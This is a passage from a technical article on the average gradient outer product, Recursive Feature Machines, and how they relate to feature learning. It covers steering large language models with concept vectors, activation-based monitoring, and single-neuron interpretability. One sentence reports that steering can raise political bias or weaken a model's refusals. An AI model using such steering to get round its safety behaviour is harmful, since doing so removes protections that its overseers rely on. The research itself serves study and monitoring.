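This is the matrix $C$ that Neural LoFi uses, apart from a constant factor and a multiple of the identity. The expected AGOP of the fitted machine is $2Q^2$, which has the same eigenvectors as $Q$, ranked by the absolute values of $Q$'s eigenvalues. Neural LoFi ranks them the same way but keeps only the top few, while the trace of the AGOP adds up noise from all $d$ directions.

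For $y=x_1x_2$ with 100 inputs and 1,000 examples, this approximation gives the two relevant directions about 20% of the trace, compared with 2% if all directions counted equally. The top eigenvectors may well identify the relevant directions, but the approximation in the proof is too coarse to show whether they do. In the update that Zhu and colleagues analyse, the relevant directions stand out clearly even though the added constant $\eta$ makes up almost the whole trace. It would be fairer to compare the two methods by their top eigenvectors.

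The AGOP faces a more serious obstacle if the kernel machine learns nothing. *Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering* constructs a target in which about $\sqrt d$ hidden features are quadratic functions of the $d$ inputs, and the label is a function of a quadratic combination of those features. Below about $d^4$ examples, a fixed kernel predicts no better than a constant, so its gradients contain no useful signal. Neural LoFi expands the inputs into random features that include products of pairs, then finds the hidden features from about $d^{2.5}$ examples. With 100 inputs, this is 100,000 examples instead of 100 million. In experiments with 80 to 140 inputs, Neural LoFi's error dropped near the predicted $d^{2.5}$ scale. The researchers expect RFMs with several layers to need $d^4$ examples too, but they haven't proved it.

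### Stacked RFMs and neural collapse

An ordinary RFM only stretches and rotates its original inputs, however many rounds it runs. Stacking RFMs with nonlinear layers between them makes it possible to build new features from old ones. *Average gradient outer product as a mechanism for deep neural collapse* studies such a model, called Deep RFM. At each layer, the method scales every data point to length 1, fits a kernel machine, computes its AGOP $M$ and multiplies the data by $M^{1/2}$. A fixed random layer with a nonlinear function then produces the inputs for the next layer. Deep RFM is structured much like Neural LoFi, but it uses the AGOP of a fitted predictor instead of the label-weighted matrix.

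The researchers used Deep RFM to study how neural collapse builds up over many layers. In neural collapse, the training images of each class converge to one point, and the class centres spread out as evenly as possible. For ten classes, if we subtract the overall average and scale each centre to length 1, the inner product of any two centres is $-1/9$.

The small RFM example from earlier shows how the AGOP can cause this. Its four training points were $(1,2)$ and $(1,-2)$ in one class and $(-1,2)$ and $(-1,-2)$ in the other. The square root of the AGOP after the first fit was $\mathrm{diag}(0.582,\,0.036)$. Multiplying the data by this matrix shrinks the distance between two points of the same class from 4 to about 0.14, but the distance between the classes along the first input only from 2 to 1.16. Differences within a class hardly affect the prediction, so the AGOP gives them little weight.

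In Deep RFM, this happens at every layer. On CIFAR-10, MNIST and the house-number photographs, the training images had almost completely collapsed after 18 layers. The researchers measured the spread within each class before and after each step, and found that multiplying by $M^{1/2}$ caused all of the contraction. The random layers slightly increased the spread, as expected from a nonlinear map that pushes nearby points apart.

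There is evidence for a similar process in ordinary networks. In those that started from small weights, the linear part of each layer, which changes distances according to $W^\top W$, caused more of the contraction within classes than the ReLU did. The step from $W^\top W$ to the AGOP relies on the neural feature ansatz, so it has the same exceptions. Still, this explanation takes the training data into account, unlike the most common theory of neural collapse, which treats the last layer's activations as free variables and leaves out how the network computes them from images.

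Collapse describes only the training images. A network large enough to memorise randomly labelled images can also collapse them, so collapse alone doesn't show that the features will work on new data.

### What no fixed set of features can do

The comparisons so far concern particular kernels. A stronger result, called a separation, shows that a network can efficiently learn some family of targets for which no fixed set of features of reasonable size is enough. Fixed features are chosen before seeing any data, and only a linear predictor on top of them is fit to the data.

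Shi, Wei and Liang (2022), in *A Theoretical Analysis on Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, proved such a result for inputs that mix relevant and irrelevant patterns, roughly as a photograph mixes objects and background. The label depends on how many of $k$ relevant patterns are present. A network with one hidden layer learns the relevant patterns by gradient descent, whereas a linear predictor on fixed features needs a number of features, or weights, that grows exponentially with $k$. The network's success depends on each relevant pattern correlating with the label on its own. Shi and colleagues also proved that without this structure, when all the patterns are independent and equally likely to be present or absent, no efficient algorithm in a broad class does even slightly better than guessing.

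Shi and colleagues took this result as a sign that theories which ignore the input distribution may be unable to explain why networks work. But in October 2026, Barzilai's *A Distribution-Free Separation Between Learned and Fixed Features* proved a separation that holds for every input distribution, answering an open question that Feldman and co-authors had posed earlier that year. The two results don't conflict, because they concern different targets. The family that Shi and colleagues studied includes parities, which are very hard to learn without help from the input distribution.

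Each of Barzilai's inputs has $m$ blocks of $m^2$ bits. Every block has its own rule, such as "bit 3 is on and bit 7 is off", and the label is positive if at least one block satisfies its rule. Training takes a single step on the hidden layer, with random noise added to the neurons' biases, and then fits the output weights by SGD.

The hidden layer learns to count possible violations of a rule. Suppose a neuron happens to respond only to a few positive examples that all satisfy the rule for its block, so none of them contains a bit value that would break it. The training step raises the neuron's weight on every bit value that appears in at least one of these examples and leaves its other weights almost unchanged. On a new input, the neuron's weighted sum then falls by 1 for each possible violation, meaning a bit value that appeared in none of the examples. Such neurons are rare, so the network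 has to be very wide.

Up to logarithmic factors, the logarithm of the training time grows like $m^{2/3}$, while the logarithm of the number of fixed features grows like $m$. The number of fixed features therefore eventually exceeds any fixed power of the training time. But training is still slow, and because of the logarithmic factors, the gap appears only when $m$ is very large. The division into blocks is also built into the network's design, so training doesn't have to determine which bits belong together.

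### What depth adds

A separation can also compare deep networks with shallow ones. Earlier results mostly showed that shallow networks can't *represent* certain functions at a reasonable size, which leaves open whether a deep network could learn them. Ren, Wang and Lee (2026), in *Algorithmic Separation between Constant-Depth and Logarithmic-Depth Neural Networks*, prove both halves for the same family of functions. With eight inputs, each $+1$ or $-1$, the simplest example combines three levels:

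$$\begin{aligned}f_1&=x_1x_2+x_3x_4+x_5x_6+x_7x_8,\\ f_2&=x_1x_2x_3x_4+x_5x_6x_7x_8,\\ f_3&=x_1x_2x_3x_4x_5x_6x_7x_8 .\end{aligned}$$

The target is a weighted sum of products, with each level contributing a third of the variance. Each product combines two terms from the level below, so a network can learn pairs in its first layer, groups of four in its second, and so on. Doubling the number of inputs adds one level, so about 20 levels are enough for a million inputs.

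The leap complexity of this target is 2, since the pairs introduce two inputs at a time and the later products introduce no new ones. But the conjecture of Abbe and colleagues covers only targets whose number of relevant inputs stays fixed, and here every input is relevant, so Ren and colleagues need a different argument for their proof. At each layer, their training method searches among products of a few existing features and keeps those that occur in the target. This avoids searching through all products of the inputs, whose number grows exponentially with $d$. The amount of data, the size of the network and the training time grow only as a power of $d$.

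For the other half, Ren and colleagues show that a network with a fixed number of layers behaves almost like a polynomial of degree far below $\sqrt d$. Such a polynomial can't capture products of $\sqrt d$ or more inputs, which account for at least a third of the target's variance. The network's error therefore stays above a fixed level as long as its width is at most some power of $d$.

This lower bound applies only to smooth activation functions, such as tanh or GELU, and not to ReLU. It also limits how strongly each layer may amplify its input. For three hidden layers, the limit is $d$ raised to a constant power below 1/24,576, which is at most about 1.0006 even with a million inputs. The result therefore concerns extremely large $d$. The positive half of the result uses a training method that updates one layer and one weight at a time, and Ren and colleagues don't show that ordinary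 SGD on all the layers would build the same hierarchy.

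## From small networks to large language models

Most of the networks described so far have a few layers and learn one narrow task. A large language model has dozens of layers and learns to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in a huge collection of text. Accounts of how the AGOP applies to such models tend to run together three claims:

- In each layer of a large model, $W^\top W$ closely matches a power of the AGOP, as the neural feature ansatz states.
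- Methods that use an AGOP can find directions in the model's activations that correspond to concepts, such as a mood or a language.
- The theory behind the ansatz explains how training gave the model its features.

Each claim needs its own evidence. For example, the methods for finding concepts use only the model's activations, so they could work even if its weights didn't satisfy the ansatz at all.

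### Averaging over patches and token positions

A fully connected layer multiplies one vector per data point by $W$. Convolutional networks and transformers use the same matrix many times on each data point. A convolutional layer multiplies every small patch of an image by $W$. A transformer, the design behind language models, keeps a separate vector of activations for each token in a text and multiplies each one by $W$. One data point therefore produces many gradients, and computing the AGOP requires combining them.

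Beaglehole and colleagues average over patches or token positions as well as over data points. Let $h_{ip}$ be the vector at position $p$ of data point $i$, and let $g_{ip}$ be the gradient of the output with respect to the weighted sums $Wh_{ip}$. With $P$ positions per data point,

$$K=\frac{1}{nP}\sum_{i=1}^n\sum_{p=1}^P g_{ip}\,g_{ip}^\top,\qquad A=W^\top K\,W .$$

For a convolutional layer, $A$ has one row for each number in a patch. If the first layer uses patches of 3 by 3 pixels with three colour channels, $A$ and $W^\top W$ are both $27\times27$ matrices, however large the image is. These matrices can show that a layer responds to vertical edges, for example, but not where in the image the edges matter.

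A small example makes the effect of the averaging clear. Take four inputs in a row and a layer with $W=(1,-1)$, which computes the differences $x_1-x_2$, $x_2-x_3$ and $x_3-x_4$. If the network outputs only the first difference, the averaged matrix is

$$A=\frac13\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The averaged AGOP is the same if the network outputs only the last difference, although the output then depends on entirely different inputs. If the network adds all three differences, the output is $x_1-x_4$, which doesn't depend on $x_2$ or $x_3$. But the gradient for each patch is still $(1,-1)$, because the calculation treats overlapping patches as separate inputs. In a convolutional network, the averaged AGOP therefore depends partly on how the network computes its output, even in the first layer.

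In a language model, the AGOP is an average over every token position in the sample of text, so it can understate patterns that matter only at rare positions.

### Tests on VGG, vision transformers and GPT models

In 2023 and 2024, researchers extended tests of the ansatz beyond fully connected networks. Beaglehole and colleagues summarise the results as high correlations in all layers of trained networks. Their examples are VGG convolutional networks, vision transformers (which process image patches as tokens) and GPT language models. According to UC San Diego, the formula describes feature learning in GPT-2.

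Beaglehole and colleagues also ran experiments on networks they trained themselves, VGG-11 on CIFAR-10 photographs and a small GPT model on Shakespeare. In each attention layer of the GPT model, they compared $W^\top W$ with the AGOP separately for the query, key and value matrices. Attention is the part of a transformer that moves information between tokens. The query and key matrices determine how much each token draws on the others, and the value matrix determines what information it receives.

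Both networks started from large weights, which make the ansatz harder to satisfy. As in the researchers' other experiments, the correlation was higher after subtracting the initial weights, especially early in training and in deeper layers. Developers usually release only a language model's final weights, so anyone who downloads one can calculate the correlation only without subtraction. By the end of a long training run, though, the two correlations may be similar.

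A high correlation in a transformer would still need a control. Replacing the eigenvectors of $K$ with random ones, as Beaglehole and colleagues did in a small fully connected network, would show how much of the correlation is automatic.

The largest version of GPT-2, from 2019, has 1.5 billion weights, while some models of 2026 have more than a trillion. The older results make the ansatz plausible for current models, but the correlation depends on the architecture, the starting weights and the training procedure, all of which have changed. The power in the ansatz may also differ between layers, as did the power linking activations to gradients in the transformer that Ziyin and colleagues trained on web text.

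### From labelled prompts to a concept vector

Work on concepts in language models often starts from the *linear representation hypothesis*, which holds that a concept corresponds to a fixed direction, called a concept vector, in the model's activations. If so, one can detect a concept by measuring how far the activations extend along its vector, and strengthen it by adding more of that vector to the activations.

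Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026), in *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*, describe how a Recursive Feature Machine (RFM), the kernel machine that reweights its inputs with its own AGOP, can find a concept vector:

1. Collect 400 general statements about life, money, truth and so on, and write prompts that ask the model for its thoughts on them. Begin half of the prompts with an instruction that brings in the concept, such as to speak as someone who is afraid of marriage.
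2. Run the prompts through the model. After each block of layers, record the activations at one token near the end of the prompt.
3. Label the recorded activations 1 if the prompt had the extra instruction and 0 if it didn't. For each block, fit an RFM that predicts the label from the activations.
4. Compute the RFM's AGOP. Its top eigenvector is the concept vector $v$ for that block.

Adding $\varepsilon v$ to the activations $h$ at every token steers the model as it generates text. The sign of an eigenvector is arbitrary, so one first has to check which sign of $v$ corresponds to the label 1. With that sign, a positive $\varepsilon$ strengthens the concept and a negative one suppresses it.

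This procedure computes the AGOP from the gradients of the RFM, a small separate predictor, rather than from gradients of the language model's output. A concept vector that works is therefore evidence that the activations contain a usable direction for the concept, but not that the language model's weights match the language model's own AGOP.

Simpler methods can also find a direction. *Difference of means* subtracts the average activation on inputs without the concept from the average on inputs with it. Logistic regression predicts the label from a single weighted sum, $w\cdot h$, and uses $w$ as the concept vector. Computing an AGOP for logistic regression would give no new direction, because every gradient of a function of $w\cdot h$ points along $w$. An RFM can improve on logistic regression only if its more flexible fit leads to a better direction.

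The best direction for detecting a concept may also differ from the best one for steering. Suppose a concept raises one activation by 1 and another by 2 on average, and their standard deviations are 0.1 and 4. The difference of means is $(1,2)$, which points mostly along the second activation. A classifier works better if it relies on the first, which is much less noisy. If the activations are independent and Gaussian, the best weights are the differences divided by the variances, $1/0.01=100$ and $2/16=0.125$. But steering along the classifier's direction would hardly change the second activation, which the concept normally shifts more than the first.

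### The study of 512 concepts

In February 2026, *Science* published a study by Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan, Boix-Adserà and Belkin that applied RFMs to 512 concepts in five classes: fears, moods, personas, experts in academic subjects, and people who love a particular place. *A New Method to Steer AI Output Uncovers Vulnerabilities and Potential Improvements* (Patringenaru, 2026) reports that the researchers steered some of the largest open language models, including Llama and DeepSeek. Finding and applying a concept vector took fewer than 500 training examples and less than a minute on one A100 graphics processor. The researchers couldn't test closed models such as Claude because steering requires access to a model's activations.

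The method worked in Chinese and Hindi as well as English, and the concept vectors transferred between languages. This suggests that the models represent many concepts in a way that doesn't depend much on language. The researchers could also steer a model towards several concepts at once by adding their vectors. Steering improved performance on some precise tasks, such as translating programs from Python to C++, but it can also make a model less safe, for example by increasing political bias or weakening its refusals.

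The researchers also used the concept vectors for monitoring, training predictors on the concept representations to detect hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and toxic content. These predictors were more accurate than language models that judged the text directly. One possible reason is that the activations contain information that the text doesn't, and the researchers suggest that models "know more than they express in responses". Another is that the predictors learned from labelled examples, which would help even if the text contained the same information.

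Newer and larger models were easier to steer. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues, 2026), a later study co-authored by Belkin, fits this pattern only partly. With RFM vectors at a fixed strength, the average score on 11 tasks rose from 51.3% for a Llama model with 1 billion weights to 73.8% for one with 8 billion, but only to 74.4% for one with 70 billion. These scores also depend on how well each model can do the tasks, so a small model may fail a mathematics problem even if steering makes it reason step by step.

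### Choosing the token

Whether a concept seems steerable depends heavily on details that have nothing to do with the AGOP. In the prompts that Davarmanesh and colleagues used, the last four tokens are always the same: a marker that opens a header, the word "assistant", a marker that closes the header, and a line break. They extracted concept vectors from each of these tokens in turn, using RFMs and a Llama model with 8 billion weights. The table gives the percentage of concepts they steered successfully:

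| Token | Fears | Loved places | Personas | Experts | Moods | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening marker | 74.5 | 76.7 | 46.4 | 36.3 | 72.5 | 61.3 |
| "Assistant" | 9.3 | 6.7 | 24.7 | 13.5 | 78.8 | 26.6 |
| Closing marker | 10.3 | 20.0 | 62.5 | 54.7 | 99.0 | 49.3 |
| Line break | 12.1 | 23.3 | 33.4 | 33.9 | 96.9 | 39.9 |
| Chosen by attention | 72.7 | 77.9 | 62.7 | 78.6 | 99.0 | 78.2 |

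The *Science* study used the closing marker, which gives an average of 49.3%. For each block, Davarmanesh and colleagues instead choose the token that attends most to the added instruction, assuming that its activations contain the most information about the concept. This raises the average to 78.2%. Using the best single token for each class would give 73.5%, so most of the improvement comes from avoiding unsuitable tokens.

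The full method makes two more changes. It trains the RFM to predict the token's attention to the instruction, instead of a label of 0 or 1, because the instruction may affect some prompts more than others. It also steers only the blocks where attention to the instruction is significantly high. With both changes, the method steered about 95% of the concepts.

Choosing the token by attention brought similar improvements for difference of means, linear regression, logistic regression and principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which the activations vary most. So failing to steer a concept doesn't show that the model lacks a direction for it, and a comparison between models may partly reflect which token suits each one.

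### RFMs against simpler methods

Hsu and colleagues compared RFMs with logistic regression and difference of means on tasks such as step-by-step mathematics, translation and making a text more positive. They usually extracted the direction from 200 labelled prompts. They then either used the same steering strength throughout or let the strength vary with the activations:

$$h\leftarrow h+(c\cdot h+b)\,v .$$

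Here $v$ is the fixed concept vector, and the model learns $c$ and $b$ for each block from 10 examples of the desired output. The table gives the average percentage score on the 11 tasks. The random directions come from a Gaussian distribution.

| Strength | Direction | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-70B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | RFM | 51.3 | 73.8 | 74.4 | 65.1 |
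| Fixed | Logistic regression | 55.1 | 74.3 | 76.3 | 66.3 |
| Fixed | Difference of means | 46.8 | 75.9 | 74.6 | 69.0 |
| Fixed | Random | 22.9 | 24.7 | 35.6 | 32.0 |
| Varying | RFM | 58.9 | 83.6 | 88.0 | 86.5 |
| Varying | Logistic regression | 58.9 | 81.6 | 83.6 | 80.2 |
| Varying | Difference of means | 58.6 | 77.5 | 87.2 | 82.2 |
| Varying | Random | 46.5 | 63.1 | 65.6 | 72.4 |

At a fixed strength, the RFM does slightly worse than logistic regression on all four models. When the strength varies, it is the best method on three models and ties on the fourth. Each task has 50 test prompts, so differences of one or two points could be due to chance. Averaged over the four models, varying the strength raises the RFM's score by 13 points, but its lead over the simpler methods is then about 3 points.

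A fixed strength is enough for some tasks. With RFM vectors, a fixed strength scored 86.0% on making film reviews more positive, and a varying strength scored 87.5%. But on step-by-step mathematics, varying the strength raised the score from 42% to 76%.

Successful steering is weak evidence that a direction represents the concept unless random directions fail under the same conditions. At a fixed strength they do fail, scoring less than half as much as any of the three methods. With varying strength, however, a random direction scores 72.4% on Qwen2.5-7B, higher than the RFM direction at a fixed strength. In Llama-3.1-8B, $c$ and $b$ together contain 4,097 trained numbers for each of the 32 blocks, so they can account for much of the steering effect.

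The directions differ more clearly in monitoring. Hsu and colleagues measured the activations along each direction and trained a simple classifier on the resulting number. Guessing would give about 50% accuracy. Averaged over all blocks, accuracy was 93% to 97% for RFM directions and 66% to 68% for random ones. Directions from LoRA and ReFT, two fine-tuning methods that train a small number of extra weights, scored only 68% to 74%, even though both methods steered well.

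At the best block for each task, random directions reached 85% to 96% accuracy, and RFM directions reached 98% to 99%. Taking the best of many blocks inflates the random scores, but it also shows that high accuracy at one block is not enough to identify a concept's direction. The comparison didn't include logistic regression or difference of means, so it supports using labelled examples more than it supports using the AGOP in particular.

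### How far the theory of training reaches

A high correlation in every layer of a language model would describe its weights but not explain how training produced them. The existing explanations cover much simpler cases. Beaglehole and colleagues' theorem covers the first instant of training in an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer. They expect that predicting the correlation later in training would require tracking changes in $K$, and they leave the effect of adaptive optimisers to future work.

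Adaptive optimisers matter because developers commonly use them to train language models. One of these, AdamW, divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's typical size, then applies weight decay separately. If $m_{jk}$ is the average gradient for one weight and $s_{jk}$ its typical size, the average update is roughly zero when

$$\lambda W_{jk}=-\frac{m_{jk}}{s_{jk}} .$$

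FACT, the exact formula for converged networks, is derived from this equation without the division by $s_{jk}$. When each weight has a different divisor, multiplying by $W^\top$ no longer produces the loss gradient with respect to the layer's input. FACT can therefore fail in a model trained with AdamW even after its weights have settled.

The argument about small initial weights is also less secure for transformers. In a fully connected ReLU network, making the initial weights smaller has the same effect as making the labels larger, so the weights have to move further to fit them. Beaglehole and colleagues note that this equivalence requires a network without normalisation layers, which rescale activations to a standard size. Transformers have these layers. Many also use smooth activation functions, and very small weights make a network with these functions almost linear, which could limit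 what it can learn.

### Rotating the neurons

Suppose the ansatz held exactly in a large language model. It still wouldn't show whether individual neurons have clear meanings. Let $R$ be a rotation that mixes a layer's neurons, so that $R^\top R=I$. Replacing $W$ with $RW$ gives

$$(RW)^\top(RW)=W^\top R^\top R\,W=W^\top W .$$

Each new neuron is a mixture of the old ones, but $W^\top W$ stays the same, so $W^\top W$ contains no information about which neurons respond to which of the directions that the layer amplifies.

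Rotating the neurons of a ReLU layer usually changes the function the network computes, so one might hope that the AGOP would reveal the difference. But it need not. Let $x_1$ measure how much an image resembles a cat and $x_2$ how much it resembles a car, and let both be independent standard Gaussian numbers. These two networks have four ReLU neurons each and add up their outputs:

| | Separate neurons | Mixed neurons |
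|---|---|---|
| Neurons' weights | $\pm(1,0)$ and $\pm(0,1)$ | $\pm\frac{1}{\sqrt2}(1,1)$ and $\pm\frac{1}{\sqrt2}(1,-1)$ |
| Function | $\lvert x_1\rvert+\lvert x_2\rvert$ | $\frac{1}{\sqrt2}\big(\lvert x_1+x_2\rvert+\lvert x_1-x_2\rvert\big)$ |
| $W^\top W$ | $2I$ | $2I$ |
| AGOP over the whole distribution | $I$ | $I$ |

The ansatz holds exactly in both networks, for every power. Each neuron responds to either cats or cars in the first network, and to a combination of the two in the second.

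Neurons that are easy to interpret don't guarantee that the ansatz holds, either. In Tansley and colleagues' network for $\max(x_1,0)+\max(x_2,0)$, each of the two neurons responds to a single input, yet the ansatz fails for every power.

Individual coordinates aren't equally meaningful in every part of a transformer. In a model like GPT-2, rotating the query and key vectors of an attention head together doesn't change what the model computes, because attention uses only their inner products. So there is no reason to expect a single coordinate of a query to have a meaning of its own. A transformer also has fully connected layers, called MLP layers, which apply a nonlinear function to each neuron separately. Rotating these neurons does change the computation, and the recent debate about whether neurons have clear meanings is about them.

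### Single neurons in 2026

Interpretability researchers had largely given up on interpreting single neurons because many seemed to respond to unrelated things. One well-known neuron in the image model InceptionV1, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was *superposition*, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons has to store several unrelated concepts in each neuron.

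In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread this evidence. Cammarata works at the interpretability company Goodfire and had helped find some of the original examples. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), Cammarata now thinks the cat-and-car neuron detects a V shape that cats and cars share. Cammarata also found that changing InceptionV1's architecture, while keeping its size and training data the same, made 99% to 100% of the neurons in its last layer easy to interpret.

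The main evidence for language models is a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, in which Cammarata treats each neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate poles. In this audit, roughly 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. A project that Cammarata started at OpenAI in 2023 had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, but both the models and the tools have changed since then. The new percentages also depend on how broadly one defines a single job and whether one counts weak activations.

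Cammarata attributes most apparent mixtures to the way neurons develop during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only after training might think it combined unrelated patterns, although each step followed naturally from the last.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, tested related ideas on another model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Setting the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations to zero at each step raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. They also used AI agents to write a short description of what each neuron does. A language model given one of these descriptions could predict with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would respond to a passage. The comparison passages were random text, which is probably easier to rule out than text on a closely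 related subject. Tigges and colleagues still found some neurons with several unrelated roles.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Anthropic researchers Shone and Dunlap (2026) measured what a neuron contributes to the output as well as what makes it respond. One neuron in a Llama model responds to two unrelated inputs, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, but adds the name "John" in both cases. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. Changing a single fact usually required changing many neurons, but these generally represented concepts related to the fact.

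If these findings hold up, something not reflected in $W^\top W$ must make one set of neurons preferable to its rotations. The nonlinear function is the obvious candidate, because it acts on each neuron separately. An optimiser such as AdamW could also contribute, because it rescales each weight's gradient individually, which makes its updates depend on the choice of coordinates.

Even if each neuron were easy to describe, a whole model would not be easy to understand. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to keep their loss from rising by more than 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. An explanation of how a larger model handles one token therefore has to include more neurons. According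 to *Media Monitor*, Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models.

Single neurons can also be used in place of concept vectors. When an MLP neuron is active, it adds a multiple of one fixed vector to the activations that pass from block to block, and researchers can steer a model with that vector without labelled prompts. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that MLP neurons steer models about as well as trained methods, but usually detect harmful text less accurately than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The "single neurons" that Hsu and colleagues tested were coordinates of a block's output, not MLP neurons.
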